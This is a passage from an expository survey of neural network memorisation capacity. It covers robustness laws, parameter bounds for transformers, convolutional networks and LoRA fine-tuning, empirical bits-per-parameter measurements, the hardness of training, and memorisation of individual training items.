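Bubeck and Sellke compared the growth rate with experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and stressed that the comparison was speculative. They guessed that the images behave as if they had between 15 and 150 dimensions, which puts Nd between one and ten million. In the experiments, accuracy under perturbation jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95 per cent at three million. Three million is closer to Nd than to N, but the test is weak because the dimension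 is a guess with a tenfold range.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The law of robustness holds only if the size of the weights is limited in some way. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that, with high probability, fits at least three quarters of the labels on up to 2^d/100 random inputs. Its Lipschitz constant is only of order d^(3/2), but the law would require it to grow exponentially with d. The parameter can be as large as 2^(2^d), so it stores about 2^d bits.

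For two-layer networks, the law of robustness needs no limit on the weights. Shmalo (2026) proved this, up to one logarithmic factor, in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*. The proof covers ReLU and every other continuous piecewise linear activation, with Gaussian inputs or uniform inputs on a sphere in at least three dimensions. Each ReLU unit puts a kink in the network's output along a hyperplane, and kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel. If the network has Lipschitz constant Λ, its slope lies between −Λ and Λ on both sides of a kink, so the slope can jump by at most 2Λ there. A network with huge weights but a small Lipschitz constant therefore computes a function that bounded weights could also produce, so it is enough to count the functions that bounded weights produce.

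The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of robustness for classifiers, because multiplying the output by a positive number changes Λ but no labels. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different label. Suppose a classifier's training error is below the lowest error its architecture can achieve on the whole distribution. Under isoperimetry and some regularity conditions, its average distance is then at most of order √(ln M/(Nd)) or 1/√d, whichever is larger, where M is the number of classifiers the architecture can compute. M is finite for networks with 16-, 8- or 4-bit weights, so the theorem applies to them directly. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, wider networks had larger average distances.

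The assumption about the inputs matters most. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved that for arbitrary data in a bounded region, Λ is at least of order √(N/P). This bound has no factor of d, so it requires only about N parameters for a smooth fit. They also proved a lower bound of order N^(1/d) for networks of any size, but N^(1/d) is only 1.01 for 60,000 images of 784 pixels.

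*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) examines an intermediate case, in which large deviations from the average are exponentially rare but more common than under isoperimetry. The original rate still holds as long as P times a logarithm is at most about 61N. For larger networks, the lower bound on Λ falls to order N√d/P, up to logarithms. A smooth fit then requires only about N√d parameters, which for 784-pixel images means 28 parameters per image instead of 784. Peter also constructs an example in which the bound is this weak, using inputs whose coordinates follow independent Laplace distributions.

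Having enough parameters does not guarantee a smooth fit either. Peter cites 2023 work by Bombari and colleagues on networks with a random first layer that train only the output weights. In their setting, these networks remained sensitive to small perturbations no matter how many parameters they had.

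## Counting capacity in transformers, convolutional networks and fine-tuning

Transformers and convolutional networks use each weight in many places, and fine-tuning often adjusts only a small part of a network. In both cases, P should count the separate numbers that training can change. For example, a 3 × 3 convolutional filter has nine weights and a bias, and the network applies it at 26 × 26 = 676 positions in a 28 × 28 image. A layer of 32 such filters has 21,632 outputs but only 320 parameters, while a fully connected layer with as many outputs would have about 17 million.

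Frozen weights do not count towards P if they are fixed before the data to be memorised is chosen, because they are then constants, like the activation functions. If their values depend on the data, they may already store some of the labels, so they must count.

### Which limits carry over

Several limits depend on the number of adjustable parameters, P, not on how often the network uses each one. They include the limits of P real values and 2P + 1 labels for definable networks, and of bP labels when each parameter has b bits.

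Weight sharing changes the layered count for ReLU networks only slightly. If each unit has n copies that share its weights, each layer has n times as many polynomials in the same parameters, so Warren's bound increases by a factor of n for each parameter. For the 3 × 3 filters, 676 copies add only log₂ 676, or about 9.4, bits per parameter to the logarithm of the layer's factor. The VC dimension is at most of order PL log(nP).

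Goldberg and Jerrum's limit of order P² assumes that every unit has its own bias, so units cannot outnumber parameters. When weights are shared, units can outnumber parameters, and the limit needs more care. If each layer still has parameters of its own, the number of layers L is at most P, and the layered count gives a limit of order P² log(nP). If the layers also share weights, as in a recurrent network, L can exceed P.

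### How a transformer tells contexts apart

A transformer's input is a sequence of n tokens, which are words or parts of words, each represented by d numbers. Memorisation can mean three different tasks:

- Sequence labelling requires one label for the whole sequence. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), for instance, the input is a subject and a relation, and the correct answer is the one object that completes the fact.
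- Token labelling requires a label for every token, so N sequences have nN labels.
- Next-token prediction requires a probability for every token that could come next.

The same token can need different labels in different sequences, as "bank" does in "river bank" and "bank loan". Feedforward layers process each token separately, so only attention can bring in the rest of the sequence. In the memorisation theorems, attention therefore gives each token a number that identifies both the token and its sequence. Later layers use this number to look up the label, by the same bit extraction that works for images.

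Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, need only one attention layer for this. They first select words whose counts distinguish the N sequences. They start with all the sequences in one group. As long as some group contains two sequences with different word counts, they choose a word whose count differs between the two and split the group by that count. Each chosen word adds at least one group, so N − 1 words are enough.

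A feedforward network then assigns a number to each chosen word and zero to every other word. The attention layer's query and key matrices are set to zero, so it gives all positions equal weight and averages these numbers. For example, let the words a, b and c have the numbers 1, 4 and 16.

| Sequence | Average |
|---|---|
| a a b | 2 |
| a b b | 3 |
| a c b | 7 |

Powers of four work as word values for all sequences of three tokens, but with thousands of words they would have thousands of digits. Values with only about log N digits are enough to keep the averages of N sequences apart. The word counts of each sequence form a vector, and different vectors are at least 1 apart, so the projection argument used for images gives such values.

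The resulting transformer has width 14 and depth of order √N, and it needs order d + √N parameters to label the last token of each sequence, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that every token vector has length at most r and that different tokens are at least δ apart. It also assumes that the ratio r/δ, the sequence length and the number of classes grow no faster than a power of N. The separation condition is mild for text because a fixed vocabulary has the same δ regardless of the number of sequences.

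The sequence length n has almost no effect on the number of parameters, because the same network assigns the numbers at every position. A fully connected network that takes the whole sequence as one input needs at least dn weights in its first layer.

Because averages do not depend on word order, a transformer without position codes gives the last token the same output in any two sequences that differ only in the order of the earlier tokens. The theorem therefore requires these sequences to have the same label. Position codes remove this restriction by turning the same word at two positions into two different tokens. Kim, Kim and Mozafari (2023), in *Provable Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, had already proved both versions under the same separation condition. Their constructions used order n attention layers, which gives order d + n + √N parameters for sequence labelling and d + n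 + √(nN) for token labelling, up to logarithmic factors. Kajitsuka and Sato's method removes the separate n term.

### Are these sizes the best possible?

Memorising one label per sequence requires at least order √N parameters. This lower bound follows from considering sequences that repeat a single token n times. Any weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector, so on these inputs the transformer is equivalent to a ReLU network that receives one token, and the VC bound for ReLU networks applies. Kajitsuka and Sato's upper bound is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors if d is at most of order √N.

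Token labelling takes order √(nN) parameters. Kajitsuka and Sato prove that transformers with hard attention need at least order √(nN/log(nN)). Hard attention puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position, or divides it equally among tied positions. Comparing two scores is a polynomial inequality, so the layered count still applies. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) uses a similar count and finds that the length n adds only a term of order PL log n to the upper bound on the VC dimension.

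The question is open for ordinary attention, which uses the softmax function and therefore contains exponentials. In *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved that the VC dimension of a softmax transformer of fixed size is at most of order n⁴, and constructed examples with VC dimension at least of order n. These examples have infinite capacity if sequences can have any length, even though attention is definable at each fixed length. The lower bound also means that softmax can gain far more capacity from longer inputs than hard attention can. A softmax transformer might therefore label every token with fewer than order √(nN) parameters, but nobody has built one or proved it impossible.

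All these savings require weights with many digits. When Kim, Kim and Mozafari limit each weight to b bits, the number of parameters for token labelling rises to order d + n + nN/b. Chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate text before its answer, does not avoid this. If the model makes no random choices, its weights and the input determine the intermediate text, so the limit bP still holds. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* proves that some sets of N sequences require about order N parameters with or without chain of thought.

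### Exact next-token probabilities

A language model outputs a probability for each of the ω tokens in its vocabulary. The probabilities add up to 1, so only ω − 1 of them can be chosen freely. By the dimension argument, a network that can produce any combination of distributions for N different contexts needs at least N(ω − 1) parameters.

Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, proved that a transformer with one attention layer and m hidden units can fit any strictly positive next-token distributions for any m different contexts. The contexts can have different lengths, and the theorem does not require a separation condition. The activation must be analytic near some point and not a polynomial there, a condition that GELU and tanh meet but ReLU does not.

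In the proof, attention maps each context to a single number, and for almost all choices of token and position vectors, these numbers are nonzero and distinct. If two contexts always produced the same number, e would be a root of a nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients, which is impossible because e is transcendental. The m hidden units then turn the m numbers into linearly independent vectors, and solving linear equations gives the output weights.

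This example uses N = 10,000 sequences of n = 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000. The transformer has d = 32, four attention heads of size 8 and m = 10,000 hidden units.

| Part | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Output weights, 1,000 × 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Hidden weights and biases, 10,000 × 33 | 330,000 |
| Token and position vectors, 1,100 × 32 | 35,200 |
| Attention matrices | 4,096 |
| Total | 10,369,296 |

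At least 10,000 × 999 = 9,990,000 parameters are necessary, so this transformer is within 4 per cent of the minimum. Memorising labels takes far fewer parameters if the weights can have arbitrary precision. In the next table, the first two rows omit constant factors, and their upper bounds also omit logarithms.

| What the transformer must fit | Enough | Necessary |
|---|---|---|
| One label per sequence | 100 | 100 |
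| One label per token | 1,000 | 270, with hard attention |
| Any distribution after each sequence | 10,369,296 | 9,990,000 |

With 16-bit weights, the counting bound raises the first two minimums sharply. If there are 1,000 possible labels, each carries about 10 bits, so memorising one label per sequence takes at least 6,229 parameters, and memorising one label per token takes at least 622,862.

The number of contexts can be much larger than the number of sequences. If the transformer has to predict the next token at every position, 10,000 sequences of 100 tokens can contain nearly a million different contexts, and fitting an arbitrary next-token distribution to each would take nearly a billion parameters. But in real text, many long contexts occur only once. For those contexts, the observed distribution puts all the probability on one token, so the task is closer to labelling.

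Madden and colleagues show that the limit is still linear in P when the distributions are calculated from a text. For a large vocabulary, there are texts with about 2P/(ω − 1) different contexts that no transformer with P parameters can memorise. The proof again requires definability, because the training error can approach its minimum without reaching it.

Attention can also memorise without a feedforward layer. Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis, in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers* (2023), studied a single layer with H heads of size d_h whose output for each sequence is a vector of real numbers. The layer can fit

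H · (min(n, d_h) − 1) + 1

sequences. With eight heads of size 64 and sequences of 32 tokens, that is 249. The theorem requires all sequences to have the same length and the tokens to satisfy certain conditions of linear independence. For n below d, it uses order d²N/n parameters for N sequences, while Nd output numbers require at least Nd parameters. The result is therefore optimal up to a factor of order d/n, which is constant when n grows in proportion to d.

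These results do not explain why attention works so well in practice. Kajitsuka and Sato use attention only to compute an average. Madden and colleagues replace it with a weighted average whose weights depend only on position and prove the same lower bound of m contexts.

### Networks that ignore shifts

*Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen, 2026) studies convolutional networks that give an image and all its shifted copies exactly the same label. The shifts are circular, so pixels that leave the image on one side return on the other. When the input shifts, the outputs of the convolutional layers shift with it. The network then takes the maximum over all positions, which a shift does not change.

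A network that ignores shifts gives an image and its shifted copies the same label, whatever its parameters. So if "any N distinct inputs" includes shifted copies, the network's capacity is 1, however large it is. Requiring the inputs to be far apart does not help, because an image and its shifted copy can be far apart pixel by pixel. It is more useful to count only images that are not shifts of one another. For example, 100 unrelated images of 28 × 28 pixels and all their shifts may make up 78,400 inputs, but only 100 labels can be chosen independently. The same reasoning applies to networks that ignore rotations or reflections, and to transformers that ignore word order.

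Dirksen and colleagues define the distance between two images as the smallest distance over all shifts. They then cover the images of one class with M groups, each of which contains images close to a central one in this sense. A group may be large where the other class is far away, but must be small near the boundary between the classes. The network's first layer has K random filters, and its second layer has at most one filter per group, which responds to the images in that group and to none from the other class. The number of parameters is at most of order

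(c + M) · p · K

for images with c colour channels and p pixels. The necessary K depends on the distances between the classes and the shapes of the groups.

This bound concerns one particular labelling instead of all possible labellings, so it does not depend directly on the number of images. If the classes form a few compact groups, M stays small as the data set grows. With random labels, neighbouring images often belong to different classes, so M can be close to the number of images in the class.

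On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the constructed convolutional networks had more parameters than fully connected networks built by a similar method, despite sharing weights, because each second-layer filter needs weights for every position. Weight sharing helped when Dirksen and colleagues added three shifted copies of each image. The fully connected networks then needed more second-layer units than the convolutional networks had filters, by a factor of 3.98 on MNIST and 3.92 on CIFAR-10.

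Convolutional networks that end in a fully connected layer can usually distinguish shifted copies of an image. According to Dirksen and colleagues, the only earlier memorisation theorem for convolutional networks is Quynh Nguyen and Matthias Hein's from 2018. Under that theorem, a network can fit any N real values if its last convolutional layer has at least N outputs and the small patches that the filters process differ between images.

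### Changing some of the labels

Fine-tuning starts from a trained network that may already give the right output on most of the data. Sohn, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization Capacity for Additive Fine-Tuning with Small ReLU Networks*, freeze this network and add the output of a small new network to its output. To change the outputs on N of K examples, the new network must produce any required corrections on those N and exactly zero on the other K − N.

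If the new network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, the number of units needed in the worst case is between

min(3N, K − 2) and min(3N + 1, K − 1).

The factor of three comes from the number of kinks a correction needs. When all the examples are projected onto a line, the correction for a changed example between unchanged ones must leave zero, reach the required value and return to zero, which takes three kinks. Long runs of unchanged examples need no extra kinks, because a straight line that is zero at both ends of a run is zero throughout it. For the lower bound, Sohn and colleagues place the examples at equal distances on a line, with two unchanged ones between each pair of changed ones, and alternate the signs of the corrections.

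Changing the outputs on 1,000 of 60,000 images therefore takes 3,000 or 3,001 units in the worst case, compared with up to 59,999 to fit all the images from scratch. The advantage disappears once about a third of the outputs must change. If some projection places all the unchanged examples next to each other, N + 1 units are enough. With two hidden layers, the new network needs only on the order of √N units, regardless of K.

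These theorems do not cover low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common way to fine-tune large models. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) describes LoRA as freezing a weight matrix W₀ and adding a product BA of two thin trainable matrices, where B has r columns and A has r rows. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, A and B together have r(d + k) entries, but their product has only r(d + k − r) degrees of freedom, because multiplying B by an invertible r × r matrix and A by its inverse leaves BA unchanged.

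For example, suppose we add a rank-8 product to the 256 × 256 weights in the example network and freeze everything else. Together, A and B have 4,096 entries but only 4,032 degrees of freedom, so the adapted network can fit arbitrary real values on at most 4,032 images. For labels, the layered count limits the VC dimension to about 98,600, compared with 10.2 million when all the parameters are trainable. If each entry is stored in 16 bits, the counting bound lowers the adapted network's limit to 65,536.

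*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) states that LoRA cannot fit all possible labels once the number of examples is much larger than r(d + k − r). The number must be much larger because the layered count in this example allows about 24 labels per degree of freedom. Capacity also depends on which layers are adapted. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured that adapters on feedforward layers stored at least 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size on attention layers.

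## Measuring how much trained networks memorise

Most of the bounds so far concern what a network can memorise with some setting of its parameters, whether or not training can find that setting. To measure how much trained networks memorise, researchers train them on random data and calculate how many bits of the data the weights retain. Recent results for transformers range from about half a bit to four bits per parameter, far below the 16 or 32 bits that each parameter occupies.

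### From loss to bits

The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate a data set of random sequences, choosing every token independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of V tokens.
2. Train a network on it until the loss stops falling.
3. Convert the remaining loss into bits stored.
4. Repeat with larger data sets until the number of stored bits stops growing, then do the same for networks of other sizes.

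Measuring memorisation requires random data, which a network cannot infer and so can only store. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that correctly states the value of 2^100. The model may have stored the answer or worked it out.

Without a model, specifying one token from a vocabulary of V tokens takes log₂ V bits. If a model assigns probability p to the correct token, arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, needs about −log₂ p bits. The weights therefore supply the difference, log₂ V + log₂ p bits. The following example uses a vocabulary of four tokens.

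| Probability of the correct token | Bits needed with the model | Bits stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/16 | 4 | −2 |

A confident wrong prediction counts against the model, and there is no limit to how much it can subtract.

The average of −log₂ p over all tokens is the training loss in bits. Most software reports the loss in natural logarithms, so we divide by 0.693 to convert it to bits. Suppose a network with 5,000 parameters trains on sequences of five tokens from the same vocabulary, with these invented results.

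| Sequences | Bits in the data | Loss per token, in bits | Bits stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 0.5 | 15,000 |
| 4,000 | 40,000 | 1.25 | 15,000 |
| 8,000 | 80,000 | 1.625 | 15,000 |

The network fits the small data sets completely, but as the data sets grow, the amount it memorises levels off at 15,000 bits, or 3 bits per parameter. This plateau, averaged over random data sets, cannot be higher than bP, the size of the stored weights in bits.

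The example network would be trained on random images with random binary labels, where each label contains one bit. If the loss on a million images settled at 0.4 bits per label, the network would have stored 600,000 bits, or about 2.2 per parameter. Unlike the VC dimension, this measure includes partial fits and depends on the training algorithm.

Some researchers count correct predictions instead. If the most probable token is always the right one, the weights determine the data completely, even if that token's probability is low. With four possible tokens and a probability of 0.3 for the right one, the network has stored 2 bits per token by this count but only 0.26 by the loss.

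### Early measurements

Friedland and Krell (2018), in *A Capacity Scaling Law for Artificial Neural Networks*, credit David MacKay with first interpreting a threshold unit's capacity as stored information. He treated the trained weights as a message from which a receiver who already has the inputs must reconstruct the labels. A unit can fit most labellings of up to two inputs per weight, so its capacity is about 2 bits per weight. Friedland and Krell argue that each weight in a network can store only one bit without error, however precise the weight is. Bit extraction contradicts this, because it lets a ReLU network with order √N parameters fit any labels on N well-separated inputs.

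Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made random labels a standard test of trained networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, which also contains the construction with 2N + d weights. They gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images a random label from the dataset's ten classes and kept the training settings they used for the true labels.

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy on random labels |
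|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, a convolutional network | 1,649,402 | 100% |
| Small AlexNet, also convolutional | 1,387,786 | 99.82% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.34% |

On new images, accuracy stayed near 10 per cent, the level of guessing. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also fitted images of pure noise, and began to fit them sooner than real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggested that this was because noise images are further apart than real images of the same class.

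They then trained a larger network, Inception V3, on ImageNet's 1.28 million images with random labels from 1,000 classes. It reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy without retuning. It still reached 91.2 per cent with dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. But on CIFAR-10, AlexNet failed to fit the random labels when trained with weight decay.

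These experiments give only a weak lower bound on capacity. The CIFAR-10 labels contain 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits, which is 0.10 to 0.14 bits per parameter for these networks. The data sets were too small for the amount memorised to reach a plateau. Zhang and colleagues did not look for one because they were testing explanations of why networks generalise.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a language model can store. They generated English biographies of fictional people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, fields of study, employers and pronouns. These details carry 47.6 bits per person. The names, drawn from a list of 160 million, add log₂(160,000,000/N) bits per person for N people. For 100,000 people that is 10.6 bits each, so the whole set contains about 5.8 million bits.

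Most words in a biography are predictable filler, so the average loss over all words would be misleading. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore summed the loss on only the names and details. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, GPT-2 models with 1 million to 500 million parameters reached a peak of about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

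After 1,000 appearances, the type of transformer hardly mattered, and models without feedforward layers stored as much as the others. After 100 appearances, removing those layers reduced the capacity by more than a third. Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect on the capacity, while rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

### Measurements since 2025

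Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers with up to 20 million parameters on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The amount memorised reached a clear plateau in every model, averaging 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained in a 16-bit format, with individual models between 2.86 and 3.94. Training in 32 bits doubled the size of the weights but raised the average only to 3.83.

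Morris and colleagues checked the rate by predicting the results of further experiments. They trained one model, with about 670,000 parameters, on 4,096 sequences, changing the sequence length between runs. With 4 tokens per sequence, the data contained 180,000 bits and the model stored 173,000. With 256 tokens, the data contained 11.5 million bits, far more than the predicted capacity of 2.45 million, and the model stored 2.44 million. They describe all their figures as lower bounds on capacity because gradient descent may miss better solutions.

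Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used the same method on very small transformers, with between about 5,600 and 20,700 parameters. The data were random four-token inputs, each with one random label from a vocabulary of 115, and only the labels counted towards the bits stored. Across six model widths and eight data set sizes, a line fitted to the maximum number of bits stored has a slope of 0.785 bits per parameter and an intercept of 625 bits, about 13 per cent of what the smallest model stored. Forcing the line through the origin removes the intercept and raises the slope to 0.83 bits per parameter.

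*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, from October 2026, describes a search in the opposite direction, for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn all of a fixed number of random facts. The researchers tried 60 combinations of training settings for each of two learning-rate schedules, with three random starts per combination and up to 40,000 passes through the data. The minimum width grew logarithmically with the number of facts, from about 3 for 45 facts to 19 for 49,920. For 1,560 facts or more, the narrowest networks stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, counting all parameters.

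*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, November 2026) reported that transformers memorised 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. The data set had 100,000 random 100-bit sequences, some of which appeared far more often than others, as words do in natural text.

| Study | Data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies, 1,000 appearances each | About 2 |
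| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences of tokens | 3.5 in 16-bit format, 3.8 in 32-bit |
| Song and Ye | One random label per input | 0.79 or 0.83 |
| *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* | Random facts | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random bits, with unequal repetition | 0.5 to 1 |

All five studies find that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the rates they report differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the undisclosed sizes of language models from the facts they have stored, cites both 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. For the same amount of stored information, the lower rate implies a model 1.8 times as large as the higher rate does.

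### Why the estimates differ

One reason is the length of training. Morris and colleagues always trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences, so the model saw each sequence fewer times when the data set was larger. With 8 million sequences, each appeared about 256 times, and the model stored a little over half as much as it did at the plateau. In Nguyen and colleagues' 12-layer models, the rarest sequences appeared only about 42 times.

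Song and Ye found that the training time needed to memorise a dataset rises exponentially with the share of the network's capacity it takes up. Their formula gives about 37 passes through the data for a set that takes up a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 for one that takes up half. A network trained for a fixed number of passes can therefore seem to have reached its capacity when it would memorise more with further training.

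Training settings also affect how much a network memorises. In the October study, the minimum width grew roughly as N^0.75 instead of logarithmically when only the learning rate and batch size were tuned. Random batches also caused sudden rises in the loss, which disappeared when every step used the whole data set. Song and Ye trained with dropout and strong weight decay, both of which make memorisation harder, and stopped after 100 passes without a clear improvement. These choices probably explain part of their low figure. Nguyen and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, and their largest models failed to converge.

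The studies also define a stored item differently. Nguyen and colleagues counted a sequence as 100 stored bits once the model predicted 90 per cent of it correctly, and as zero below that threshold. But if exactly 90 bits are right and the errors could be anywhere, the model supplies only about 56 bits of information. None of the studies varies all these conditions together, so they don't show how much each contributes to the differences.

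Structure in the data can make a capacity estimate too high. If A is a sibling of B, then B is a sibling of A, so a network that has stored one fact can infer the other. Counting both as independent would double the apparent capacity. In the October study, transformers needed less width for symmetric facts than for random ones, but only after thorough tuning.

When inputs have structure, counting label bits can miss some of what a network stores. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) shows that training on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images can help or hinder a network when it later trains on new images, so the weights must store something about the images as well as the labels.

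Finally, the largest value measured over a few data sets may be below the network's capacity. If all the data sets are too small, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the maximum reflects the size of the data. If their sizes are far apart, one may be too small to fill the network and the next too large to learn in the time available. Song and Ye made each data set about 1.4 times as large as the one before, and they caution that their maxima are amounts the networks stored, not upper limits.

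### Which parameters to count

For 49,920 facts, the trained transformer had 99 per cent of its parameters in the embedding table, which has a row of trainable numbers for each entity and relation. With 16,640 entities, three relations and a width of 19, the table had 316,217 parameters. The attention and feedforward layers had only 4,617, or one for every eleven facts. Logarithmic growth in width is therefore not enough to show that trained transformers come close to the theoretical minimum of order √N parameters.

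The facts contained about 700,000 bits. That is 152 bits for each parameter outside the embedding table, more than a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must be in the table. The average across all the parameters is 2.18 bits. Both the table and the whole model grow in proportion to the number of facts.

Another experiment in the October study supports counting every parameter. The researchers kept the number of facts at 9,216 but used fewer entities and more relations, which made the embedding table smaller. The minimum width then rose sharply. The last two columns of the table below follow from the reported widths.

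| Entities | Relations | Minimum width | Share of parameters in the table | Bits per parameter, counting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,216 | 1 | 6 | 99% | 2.17 |
| 3,072 | 3 | 15.3 | 94% | 2.13 |
| 576 | 16 | 38 | 56% | 2.09 |
| 96 | 96 | 45 | 26% | 1.81 |

As the embedding table shrank, the rest of the network had to grow, and the overall rate stayed close to 2 bits per parameter. Adding layers gave a similar result. At a width of 8, the largest set of facts that the transformer could learn rose from 730 with one layer to 4,850 with sixteen. At both depths, that is about 2 bits per parameter if the embedding table is included.

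### Why training falls short of what exists

Morris and colleagues' models stored only about a fifth of what the file size allows with 16-bit weights, and about an eighth with 32-bit weights. They fall much further short of constructions that use weights of unlimited precision.

Part of the explanation may be that finding the right weights is a hard computational problem. To fit the data exactly, a single ReLU unit must satisfy w·x + b = y for each example with a positive target y, and w·x + b ≤ 0 for each example with target zero. Standard methods can quickly check whether any weights satisfy these linear constraints. With k hidden units, we also have to decide which units are on for each example, with up to 2^k combinations per example.

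According to *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018), fitting a certain network of three ReLU units is NP-hard, even when an exact fit exists. A method that was fast in every case would therefore also solve a large class of other problems for which no fast method is known. Froese and Hertrich proved in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) that finding the weights with the smallest error is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and two inputs.

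The problem may be even harder with a second output. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) proves that, for ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs, deciding whether some weights bring the total error below a given threshold is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) had proved the same for specially designed architectures. For activations that are not algebraic, such as the sigmoid, *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) notes that there may be no algorithm that always gives an answer.

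These hardness results concern the worst case, and the difficulty largely disappears when a network has more parameters than it needs. For instance, the ReLU construction with 2N + d weights only requires sorting the projections of the examples and solving one simple equation for each. Hardness could therefore explain why training does not find the smallest networks that can memorise the data, but not why trained networks memorise no more than 2 or 3.6 bits per parameter.

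There are also proofs that gradient descent succeeds, but they need at least about as many parameters as examples. Most of them use the Jacobian J of the network's outputs on the data. Near the starting point θ₀, the outputs of a wide network change almost linearly with the parameters:

F(θ) ≈ F(θ₀) + J(θ − θ₀).

Let r be the list of errors on the N examples. If gradient descent reduces the sum of their squares in very small steps, r changes at a rate proportional to −JJᵀr. The matrix JJᵀ is called the neural tangent kernel. If its smallest eigenvalue is positive and J stays nearly constant, every error shrinks exponentially towards zero. But JJᵀ is an N × N matrix of rank at most P, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero whenever P is less than N. This argument therefore applies only when the network has at least as many parameters as there are examples.

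*Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets can Memorize Training Data Efficiently* (2019) notes that many early proofs of memorisation required at least order N² neurons in every layer, where N is the number of training examples. For 60,000 images, that means billions of neurons per layer. *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization* (2019) reduced the requirement to about N parameters, up to logarithmic factors. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2022) proved a similar result for deep networks, which need only about √N neurons.

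No comparable guarantee is known for bit extraction, and there is reason to doubt that gradient descent would find the required weights. When a network folds a stored number eight times, the result is a zigzag function of that number with 256 pieces. The slope gives the direction to move within the current piece, but doesn't indicate which piece has the right digits. *Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets* says it is unclear whether gradient descent can find the weights efficiently even for the more modest construction with order N parameters and √N neurons.

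### Whether a particular item is stored

Morris and colleagues mention a language model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token, so it cannot have memorised most of its training data. If each item took 704 bits, like the random sequences, the model could store about 41 million items in full.

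The average does not determine which items a model memorises. If a book has 100,000 tokens, and storing it takes 3 bits per token beyond what a good model of English can predict, the whole book needs 300,000 bits, about a hundred-thousandth of the model's capacity. Nguyen and colleagues note that commercial language models can reproduce much of the first *Harry Potter* book when given its first few words.

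Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated, and in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments they memorised the most frequent sequences first. The rest of the training data also matters. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much junk text, and after 100 appearances of each biography the model stored only a twentieth as many facts from them as it did without the junk. When each biography began with a special token, the model stored half as many as without the junk.

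A network can memorise unusual examples even when they are not duplicated in its training data. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million parameters on more web text than it could memorise, after removing all duplicates. The model memorised passages with rare words most strongly. Seventeen of the twenty most memorised passages contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and the model could reproduce one Japanese passage when given only its first token.

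A membership test guesses that a passage was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below some cut-off. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1, the test scored 0.96 for a model with 1.56 billion parameters trained on 19 million sequences, but only 0.55 when the model was trained on 171 million. With the larger training set, the test barely beats guessing on the average passage, but an unusual passage may still stand out.

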